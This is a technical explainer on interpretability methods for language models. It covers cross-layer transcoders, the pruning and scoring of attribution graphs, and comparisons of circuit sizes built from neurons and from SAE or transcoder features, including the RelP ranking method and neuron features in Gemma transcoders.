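$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over layers, and the second is a penalty on active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate. $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ concatenates all the vectors that feature $i$ writes, so a feature that writes to ten layers adds at most one full penalty, whereas ten separate features could add ten. The objective therefore favours merging repeated work into one feature, which reduces the number of nodes.

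The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

Even with the largest CLT, the 18-layer replacement model matches the original's top prediction only about 50% of the time, and its errors can build up from layer to layer. For circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a *local* replacement model, which is specific to one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that run, and add back the CLT's error at each layer and token. By construction, the local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in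 the same way.

### Edges, influence and pruning

In the local replacement model, the only remaining nonlinearity is the one inside each feature. The direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is therefore an exact sum:

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

$J_{\ell\to\ell_t}$ is the linear map from the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and the token of $s$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell_t$ and the token of $t$, through the residual connections and the frozen attention heads. The edge weight is the same product as for the single-layer transcoder, summed over all the layers that $s$ writes to. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

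These edges form an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. With around a hundred features active per token, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$.
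2. Add up the influence along paths of every length: $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$.
3. Read each node's total influence on the output tokens from $B$, weighting the output tokens by their probabilities.
4. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for 80% of the total.
5. Prune the remaining edges in the same way, keeping 98% of their influence.

With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500.

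### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores summarise how much of a graph the features explain. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens, rather than starting at error nodes. The *graph completeness score* is the average share of each node's direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

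Here is a small graph with two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The number on each edge is the share of the receiving node's input that arrives along that edge.

```
input  --0.6-->  f1  --0.5-->  logit
error  --0.4-->  f1
input  --1.0-->  f2  --0.3-->  logit
error  ---------------0.2-->   logit
```

Influence from the input reaches the logit along two routes, so

$$\text{replacement} = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 1.0 = 0.60$$

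The remaining 0.40 comes from errors, 0.20 directly and $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$ through $f_1$.

For completeness, the logit has weight 1, $f_1$ has weight 0.5 and $f_2$ has weight 0.3. Their error-free shares are 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 1.0}{1 + 0.5 + 0.3} = \frac{1.4}{1.8} \approx 0.78$$

Completeness is higher because it counts the edge from $f_1$ to the logit as fully explained, even though errors supply 0.4 of the input to $f_1$.

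When researchers prune a graph, the nodes they remove count as errors. Dropping $f_2$, for example, lowers the replacement score to 0.30 and completeness to $(0.5 + 0.3)/1.5 \approx 0.53$. Researchers can keep pruning further and plot either score against the number of nodes left, as in a faithfulness curve.

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, also applies these scores to small subgraphs that users put together. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a version in which only influence through the grouped features counts towards replacement. A score for such a subgraph isn't comparable with one for all the active features, even though the two have the same name.

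### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with *per-layer transcoders*, which are ordinary transcoders trained separately on each layer. In these examples, each set had 10 million features in total.

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

These numbers come from individual example graphs. The scores are for a prompt about patent examiners, and the path lengths are for an analogy between capital cities. The researchers also plotted averages over 260 prompts. In those averages, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders was also the biggest methodological improvement, and adding more features gave diminishing returns.

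The completeness scores are almost equal while the replacement scores are far apart, and path length can explain most of this difference. If about 80% of each node's input is free of errors, a path of 2.3 steps keeps roughly $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of its influence, and a path of 3.7 steps at 78% keeps $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. The reported replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. The match is this close partly by luck, since the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, but the calculation suggests that CLTs score better mainly because their paths have fewer steps at which errors can enter.

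The paths are shorter because CLTs merge repetitions. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 that consists entirely of features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The CLT graph has only features in layer 1 in their place. One likely reason for the repetition is that the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to stop new information from drowning it out. A CLT feature can write to many layers at once and do all the amplifying itself. (It can also hide steps that the original model really takes, which is a question about the mechanism more than about size.)

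Ameisen and colleagues don't give a single figure for how many nodes cross-layer transcoders save. On the capitals prompt, the average path has 2.3 edges with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, so it passes through 1.3 features instead of 2.7, or about half as many. The whole graph may not shrink by half, because graphs also differ in how many paths run in parallel. Still, this suggests a saving of around a factor of two, which is far smaller than the gaps Marks and colleagues reported between features and output coordinates.

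Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take more compute to train per feature than per-layer transcoders, because they have roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters for the same number of features, where $L$ is the number of layers. With equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others.

### How small a graph can get

The clearest numbers on graph size come from one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Ameisen and colleagues pruned its CLT graph to four different levels:

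| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the first 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers completeness by 0.04, while later cutting only 28, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12. A small set of nodes carries much of the influence, and the many others each add a little.

No row is obviously the right one, so one could use the same graph to say that this acronym takes 27 nodes or 236. The researchers chose the default setting by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and having a graph that people can read. An acronym is also an easy case. Pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

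### Neurons below a threshold

Ameisen and colleagues also tested neurons. They set every neuron with an activation below a threshold to zero, treated the remaining neurons as the features, and repeated this over a range of thresholds. For the graphs, they used roughly the threshold at which the neurons' automated interpretability scores equalled those of their smallest dictionaries.

Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders both substantially outperformed thresholded neurons on every measure of dictionary quality: reconstruction error, number of active units and interpretability.

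The researchers used a threshold because they had found that neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations, and a graph full of nodes that nobody can interpret isn't much use. The comparison therefore measures how much of the model we can explain with neurons if we only use them where they are about as interpretable as features.

Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the simplest comparison, which would keep the tracing method the same and replace the CLT with ordinary neurons. Unlike the CLT graph, a graph with every neuron has no error nodes, because the reconstruction is exact, so both scores are 1 before pruning. One could then prune the two graphs to the same number of nodes, count the removed nodes as errors in both, and compare their scores.

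The threshold removes neurons before tracing begins, based on their activation rather than their influence on the output. A neuron that fires weakly but has large output weights never enters the graph. Thousands of small contributions that together matter a lot go into the error nodes. If the threshold applies to the signed value, as the description implies, it also removes every negative activation, however large. In a gated MLP, that would discard much of what the neurons contribute.

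So the objection is strong as far as circuit size is concerned. The baseline shows that highly active neurons are a poor substitute for a dictionary, but it doesn't show whether a pruned graph of ordinary neurons would need more nodes than a pruned CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues still expect graphs of raw neurons to yield plenty of interesting insights, and Shabalin and Piotrowski later reported that neuron graphs were useful for circuit analysis despite lower replacement scores.

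In one example, Arora and colleagues traced a neuron circuit without an activation threshold. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and kept each neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, 257 neurons remained. That is close to the 236 nodes of the least pruned acronym graph, but the model, the prompt and the rule for keeping nodes are all different, so the similarity proves little, though it makes it hard to assume that neuron graphs must be many times larger.

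### Why these scores are not faithfulness

The share of influence a graph keeps and the faithfulness of a circuit are different measures, and we can't convert one into the other. A graph that keeps 80% of the influence doesn't necessarily have a faithfulness of 0.80.

We measure faithfulness by ablating parts of the original model, whereas we compute the graph scores by adding up edges in the local replacement model. The graph scores also ignore signs. Suppose a node receives +5 from features and −4 from an error node, for a total input of 1. In absolute values, the features supply $5/9 \approx 0.56$ of the input. But removing the error would raise the input to 5, five times its original value. If this node were the output and the ablated baseline were zero, the graph score would be 0.56 and the faithfulness would be 5.

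Error nodes raise faithfulness in the circuits of Marks and colleagues, but in an attribution graph, influence that starts at an error node lowers the replacement score. A dictionary that leaves large errors could therefore give a highly faithful circuit and a poor replacement score.

The two approaches also explain different quantities. In the verb-agreement experiments, the metric was a difference between two logits, and mean ablation preserved whatever the sentences had in common without adding nodes to the circuit. An attribution graph traces the output on a single prompt with no such baseline, so it also has to include the general context, such as features that detect that an addition prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues call such nodes boring but necessary, and often leave them out of their simplified diagrams. In a faithfulness curve over a set of addition prompts, the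 mean activations could supply much the same information.

Influence is still a reasonable way to rank nodes. In a test on 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Influence was also a better predictor of how ablating a feature affected the model's output than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output. But it doesn't measure how faithful the top 55 nodes would be if researchers ablated the rest of the original model's computation.

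The 55 nodes of the acronym graph and the roughly 100 nodes of the verb-agreement circuit therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same curve. To compare them, someone would have to keep the features in the pruned graph, ablate all the others, and measure the same metric for both circuits.

### Graph sizes in open models

Anthropic hasn't released its dictionaries, but other researchers can now run the method on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, a public library that computes and prunes attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. They report that cross-layer transcoders give sparser circuits than per-layer transcoders and are harder to train, but they don't say by how much.

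One of their examples repeats the question about Dallas in Gemma-2-2B. Their annotated graph has 22 feature nodes, including a group for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and boosted those for California, the model's top answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. For their own version of the question, Arora and colleagues picked 23 of their 257 neurons by hand for having particularly meaningful descriptions. So people chose about as many features as neurons to explain the same reasoning. Neither group measured the faithfulness of its selection, so these counts are better evidence of how many nodes fit in a readable diagram than of how many the computation needs.

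Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama dictionary has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, and training took 17 hours on eight GPUs. Their paper, *CLT-Forge*, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, both higher than in the 18-layer model's example. A GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' scored 0.77 on replacement. Open dictionaries can therefore score high on small models, but the models and prompts differ too much to rank the results.

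Draye and colleagues say attribution graphs quickly grow to hundreds of nodes, partly because similar features appear in several layers. They describe CLT graphs as much more compact, but don't give node counts for the two kinds of dictionary at equal scores.

Other studies fix the share of influence and let the size vary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features behind 80% of the effect on the output and the edges behind 95%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses transcoder circuits, keeps 80% and 98%. Unpruned graphs can be large, so before pruning, the paper limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features to fit the graph in memory. One graph that keeps 80% of the influence can be several times larger than another that does.

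The count also depends on how finely a dictionary splits concepts into features. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied CLTs to the greater-than task and found hints that different dictionaries may break down the same mechanism differently. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes an early attempt to train a CLT for Pythia-70M, together with SAEs for its attention layers, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", still had 169 incoming connections. Most came from features that seemed to fire on "of" in different contexts, although a single "of" feature would have been enough.

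Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. The graph for any one prompt can therefore be small even though a circuit covering all twelve would need many more features. Marks and colleagues measured their circuits on a set of sentences, whereas the 55 nodes of the acronym graph explain a single completion.

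## Does the saving survive a better choice of neuron?

For verb agreement, most of the saving disappears with a better choice of neuron. Arora and colleagues (2026) reused Marks and colleagues' sentences and code, but counted MLP neurons instead of output coordinates and ranked them with RelP instead of integrated gradients. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons then reproduced almost all of the behaviour, and circuits of SAE features needed about as many nodes.

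### The set-up in Llama 3.1 8B

The four sentence structures, the metric and the mean ablation are the same as in the original experiment. The main difference in design is that each curve uses nodes from only one kind of vector. Marks and colleagues put features of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream into the same circuit. Arora and colleagues plot two curves for each of these, one using coordinates as nodes and one using SAE features, and add a curve for MLP neurons. In all the curves for MLP units, the attention heads run normally and don't count towards circuit size, so this doesn't obviously favour neurons or features.

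The features come from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, eight times the number of entries in the vector. As in the original experiment, an error node can join a feature circuit if its attribution score is high enough, and it counts as one node even though it holds 4,096 numbers. Neuron circuits have no error nodes, so the counting rule, if anything, favours the features.

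### A hundredfold difference between two kinds of neuron

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates at similar faithfulness, even though there are more neurons to choose from. Llama's 32 layers have 458,752 MLP neurons and 131,072 MLP output coordinates per token.

The factor is about the same in Gemma-2-2B, where Marks and colleagues reported a roughly 100-fold gap between features and output coordinates. Most of that gap therefore looks like a weakness of output coordinates rather than of neurons in general. The two factors don't cancel exactly, because the original circuits also contained coordinates of the attention outputs and the residual stream, which have no equivalent of the MLP neuron.

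The down projection makes so much difference because it spreads each neuron's output over many coordinates. An active MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed direction to the residual stream, and in Llama that direction has 4,096 entries. By the same calculation as for features, it takes about 500 output coordinates to pass on half of what one neuron adds, and about 1,800 to pass on nine tenths. Neurons in the same layer share those coordinates, so a whole circuit needn't grow by a factor of 500, but a factor of 100 is unsurprising.

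This explains why output coordinates do badly, but not why MLP neurons do well, since the model could have spread the information about the subject over thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity prevents this by making the hidden activations a privileged basis, so training tends to use individual neurons for separate functions.

They present this as a hypothesis, but the attribution scores are consistent with it. MLP neuron scores vary more than those of the other kinds of coordinate and have more extreme values at the top, so a circuit built from the highest scores down needs fewer nodes to reach the same total effect. The neuron scores are also distributed more evenly over the layers. The top-scoring MLP output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers, so a small circuit of them includes little of what the earlier MLPs compute.

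Neuron importance scores fall quickly for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The highest is 0.516, the tenth highest is 0.197, and the hundredth is 0.033. Of the top 100 nodes, 82 are at "cars", the last token before the verb, 14 are at "secretaries" and 4 are at "near". These nodes come from 91 different neurons, since some neurons matter at more than one token.

Many of these neurons have interpretable roles. At "secretaries" and "near", most are in the middle layers and encode whether the noun is singular or plural. At "cars", most are in late layers and encode the grammatical number of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive activations on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Shabalin and Piotrowski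 count the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as separate units, so they would count this neuron as two.

### How RelP ranks the nodes

Under integrated gradients, MLP neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. The second change was to the ranking. RelP, short for relevance patching, scores a node by multiplying the change in its activation by a gradient, just as attribution patching does, but the gradient comes from a modified model:

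$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(a) = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the modifications from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among the units of each layer in turn. Arora and colleagues developed the same method concurrently and adopted the name. In a model like Llama it has four rules:

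- **Normalisation.** Before each attention or MLP block, the model divides the residual stream by its root mean square. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- **Attention.** RelP treats the attention weights as constants, so each head becomes a fixed weighted sum of what it reads from the tokens.
- **Activation function.** Llama's nonlinearity is $\text{SiLU}(g) = g \cdot s(g)$, where $s(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. RelP holds $s(g)$ fixed and lets only the first $g$ vary.
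- **Products.** A gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the residual stream. RelP halves the gradient that passes through the product.

The constants are the values the original model computes on the sentence, so the modified model produces the same output and only its gradients differ. Arora and colleagues use the modified model only to rank the nodes, then measure faithfulness on the original model.

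RelP's rule for the activation function deals with saturation, the problem that integrated gradients were meant to solve. SiLU has its lowest point near $g = -1.28$, where its value is about $-0.28$ but its gradient is zero, so ordinary attribution patching would assign $g$ no effect there. RelP holds $s(g)$ fixed, which gives a slope of $s(-1.28) \approx 0.22$. This equals $\text{SiLU}(g)/g$, the average slope between 0 and $g$. Integrated gradients would give the same slope for this function if the path started at zero, but RelP needs only a single backward pass.

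### Why RelP halves gradients through products

The half rule prevents double counting. With $s$ held fixed, the activation of a gated neuron is

$$a(x) = s\,(w_g \cdot x)(w_u \cdot x)$$

where $w_g$ and $w_u$ are the two vectors that read the stream $x$. To divide $a$ among the entries of $x$, we multiply each entry by its gradient and add up the results:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i} = s\,(w_g \cdot x)(w_u \cdot x) + s\,(w_u \cdot x)(w_g \cdot x) = 2a$$

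Each of the two factors gets full credit for the product, so the total is twice the activation. Halving the gradient corrects the total to $a$. The sum is already correct for a linear function, and the other three rules make everything else in the model linear. With all four rules, the scores of the residual-stream coordinates at any layer, across all tokens, add up to the output we are trying to explain.

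Without the half rule, each gated MLP would double the influence passing through it, so influence that passes through three of them would count $2^3 = 8$ times. Neurons in early layers would rank too high because their influence passes through more MLPs, and a circuit of the top 200 would contain the wrong neurons.

The proof covers scores that multiply activation by gradient, with zero as the baseline. In the verb-agreement experiments with paired sentences, the score instead uses the difference between two activations, while the constants come from only one of the sentences, so the scores may not add up exactly to the change in the output. The half rule still keeps early and late neurons on the same scale, which is what matters for a ranking.

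There is also direct evidence that RelP estimates effects more accurately than a plain gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with the effects measured by activation patching, using 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching, which uses the plain gradient, and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The MLP scores are for whole outputs rather than individual neurons, so they support RelP but don't show how accurate it is for the nodes considered here.

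### About 200 neurons

With RelP ranking, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and complement faithfulness. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the neurons at a single token, and an even smaller share of those across a whole sentence. The high faithfulness is as notable as the small size, because the original numbers were only for "half" and "most" of the behaviour.

Most of the improvement came from switching from output coordinates to MLP neurons, which reduced circuit size about 100-fold and left neuron circuits slightly larger than feature circuits. RelP closed the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues plot that gap without giving a factor for it, but they describe the neurons as "somewhat" less sparse, which suggests that it was small compared with the 100-fold reduction.

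Besides the neuron circuits, RelP improved the circuits of MLP output coordinates and residual-stream coordinates. It slightly improved those of SAE features from the MLP outputs, but didn't improve those of SAE features from the residual stream. Since the MLP-output features were also ranked with RelP, the neurons didn't catch up with them merely by having a better ranking method. Integrated gradients had ranked the neurons less accurately than the features, which made neuron circuits look larger than they needed to be.

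In this result, neurons match SAEs on the MLP outputs but don't beat them. Parity would still be enough reason for a researcher to try neurons first, because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. A feature circuit that is no smaller would need some other advantage, such as being easier to read, to justify the added training and error.

### Unpaired sentences, zero ablation and Gemma

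Most behaviours don't come with pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with only the original sentences, and compared each activation with zero instead of its value in the partner sentence.

Ranking neurons is harder without paired sentences. A neuron that is equally active for singular and plural subjects scores zero when the sentences are paired, but without pairs it can score high enough to enter the circuit, even though mean ablation would leave its activation almost unchanged. MLP neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The same was true when the researchers set the units outside the circuit to zero instead of the mean.

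They also ran the paired experiment on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. They tried dictionaries of about 16,000 and about 65,000 features for the 2B model, and only the smaller size for the 9B model. The wider dictionaries didn't give noticeably smaller circuits, which makes it less likely that small dictionaries kept the feature circuits in Llama from being smaller.

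The wording for the Gemma models is more cautious than for Llama. MLP neurons "approach" the features in one Gemma model and "remain competitive" in the other, which could mean that features kept a small lead. The large difference between MLP neurons and output coordinates is clear in both models.

### How far the parity extends

These results all concern verb agreement in short sentences built from templates. Agreement depends on a single property with two values, and tokens at the same position play the same role in every sentence of a set. The four sentence structures can't test whether a behaviour that draws on many rare concepts would need many more neurons. It might, since superposition should matter most when a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

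The choice of dictionaries is another limit. The SAEs came from two public collections and were trained to reconstruct activation vectors, not to give small circuits. Better dictionaries might put features ahead again. More importantly, the experiment includes no transcoders, whose features are the closest counterpart to MLP neurons because both stand between the input and output of an MLP layer. Parity has therefore been shown only for SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski later studied transcoders with a different approach and found that many of their features are close to single neurons.

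Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 also both use gated MLPs, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models store more features without making their activations less sparse. If so, neurons could do worse in models without gates, such as Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, where the early comparisons found that features had the advantage. The newer results don't overturn the older ones for those models. They might also understate how well neurons will do in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many MLPs for each token and so leave most neurons out of the computation.

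### Many edges between few neurons

A circuit also has edges, and here the neuron circuits look much less compact. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to about 500,000 edges per example, and ranked the edges by how much of the output flows through them. For a source neuron $s$ and a target neuron $t$, the flow is

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{contribution of } s \text{ to } a_t}{a_t} \times \text{score of } t$$

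If the source supplies 2 of the target's activation of 5, and the target's score is 0.3, the flow is $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$.

They then removed the weakest edges and any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. The best method reached a faithfulness of over 0.80 with about 100,000 edges. They call this 10% of the candidates, though it is 20% of the 500,000-edge maximum for one example.

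The best method was RelP, modified to block gradients through the MLP layers between two neurons when calculating the edge between them. Each edge then represents only the direct effect of one neuron on the other, and any effect through a third neuron belongs to other edges. Leaving those indirect effects in gave worse circuits, as did using integrated gradients.

If all 1,000 neurons stayed in the circuit, 100,000 edges would mean an average of 100 leaving each neuron, too many for anyone to read in a diagram. But we can't conclude that features would do better, because the experiment compared only ways of ranking edges between neurons. Neuron and feature circuits have been found to need similar numbers of nodes, but there is no comparable result for edges yet.

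### Dallas, Texas and Austin in neurons

To test whether neuron circuits are also understandable, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic's researchers had used cross-layer transcoders to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers that question in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

The Dallas circuit has 257 neurons. The 12 neurons the researchers excluded by hand were always active. Each was in a different layer, and they appeared in every dataset and at many tokens, so their activity carried no information about the task.

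The 23 neurons that they picked out for their descriptions fell into the same six groups that Anthropic's researchers had found among features:

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The researchers tested each group by steering, which means multiplying the activations of all its neurons by the same number. Steering changed the model's most likely answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, when they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

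This is good evidence that the groups affect the answer in the expected way, but weaker evidence that the 23 neurons are the circuit. The researchers picked a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, and a neuron at minus four times its usual activation can affect the output much more than it ever does in normal operation. The rest of the model was running as usual, so the test doesn't show whether the 23 neurons could produce "Austin" without the other 234.

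One neuron had a large effect on its own. It had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its description is *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For more than half of them, this changed the most likely answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The effect was similar across many questions, so the neuron's role isn't specific to the Dallas prompt.

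### Addition and opposites

Two more tasks from the work on cross-layer transcoders gave similar results. For addition, Arora and colleagues traced circuits for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that matter only when the answer ends in a particular digit. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a neuron's score is higher on a random sum with that last digit than on a random sum without it. A value of 0.5 is chance, and values near 0 or 1 mean the score separates the two kinds of sum almost perfectly.

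For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The neuron for sums ending in 2 reached 0.998. Some of the hundreds of thousands of neurons searched might get scores this extreme by luck, so the researchers ran the same search for remainders after division by other numbers. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The scores for last digits are therefore very unlikely to be due to luck.

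To study opposites, they asked the model for the opposite of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons that strongly encoded the language of the prompt, and tens that encoded the word or the property it describes, such as temperature. No single neuron represented the idea of an opposite in all the prompts, and none controlled the output language by itself. So some easily named concepts correspond to single neurons in this model, while others apparently don't. The searches measured how well individual neurons track a property, not how many neurons the model needs to produce the answer, so they are better evidence about interpretability than about circuit size.

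### Making a neuron circuit readable

Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026), automates what they had done by hand with the 23 neurons.

Their method describes each neuron by two lists of numbers. One list gives how much each token of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other gives how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. Neurons with similar lists go into the same cluster, and a language model writes a description of each cluster. The two lists have to match separately, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions go into different clusters.

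They ran this on the state capitals with 64 clusters for the whole set of questions. In the Dallas example, 25 of the clusters appear in the results. The researchers set the neurons of one cluster at a time to zero and recorded the model's answer:

| Cluster set to zero | Probability of "Austin" | Most likely other answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | |
| Capital city first token | 0.2% or less | Texas, 93.4% |
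| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| Capital city initiation | 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
| Not southern capitals | 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

Setting neurons to zero is a stricter test than multiplying them by a hand-picked number, and the two steps of the reasoning still appear. When the first cluster in the table is zeroed, the model names the state instead of its capital. The same happens with the California question, where "California" becomes the most likely answer at 87.1%. Zeroing the Dallas cluster greatly reduces the model's confidence about which state is meant, but "Austin" keeps more than half of the probability, so other neurons must also carry some of that information. Zeroing any of the other 23 clusters leaves "Austin" at 87.9% or higher.

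The automatic descriptions were also reasonably accurate. Arora and colleagues had a language model use each description to predict the cluster's effects, then measured how well the predictions correlated with the real effects. On the hand-made groups from the first paper, automatic descriptions of which words activate a group did about as well as an expert's, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. For descriptions of how a group affects the answer, the automatic ones scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65.

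Grouping neurons into clusters makes a circuit quicker to read but no smaller, because the circuit still needs every neuron in each cluster. The same is true of feature circuits, whose readable diagrams also depend on people grouping the nodes. It is therefore fair to compare clusters of neurons with clusters of features, or single neurons with single features, but not 25 clusters with 257 neurons or a few dozen features.

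## Are many transcoder features neurons under another name?

In the later layers of current models, many transcoder features are neurons under another name. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the MLP layers they imitate. In late layers, about half of feature activations came from features whose weights nearly copy those of a single neuron. A circuit built from such features should need about as many nodes as one built from neurons. Early layers contain fewer of these copies, so feature circuits could still need fewer nodes there.

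### Turning a gated MLP into a transcoder

A transcoder feature reads with one vector, its encoder, and writes with another. A gated neuron also writes with one vector, $w_{\text{down}}$, but its activation $a = \sigma(g)\,u$ depends on two reading vectors, through $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$. To compare a neuron with a feature, we need a single reading direction for the neuron.

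When a neuron is strongly active, $g$ is usually large and positive, and in that range $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$. The activation is then roughly $g\,u$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

The gradient is $3(w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}})$ if $g = 3$ and $u = 3$, and $3(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}})$ if $g = 3$ and $u = -3$. The neuron therefore responds to the sum of its two reading vectors when its activation is positive and to their difference when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this sum and difference the neuron's *effective encoders*. Because the two are nearly orthogonal, Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one that writes $w_{\text{down}}$ and one that writes $-w_{\text{down}}$.

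The approximation depends on $g$ and $u$ being of similar size. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average reading direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. The approximation may not hold for weak activations, but the method mostly discards those. At each token, it keeps the $k$ units with the largest absolute activations, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and sets the others to zero.

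The MLP can now be treated as a narrow transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B, each MLP layer has 20,480 units, two for each of its 10,240 neurons, while the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer has 262,144 features.

### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski define a *neuron feature* as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity to those of the same neuron. They use a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Matches this close are very unlikely to occur by chance. In Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best match among 20,480 random directions would be around 0.08. In most of the transcoders, neuron features also form a visible cluster separate from the rest of the dictionary.

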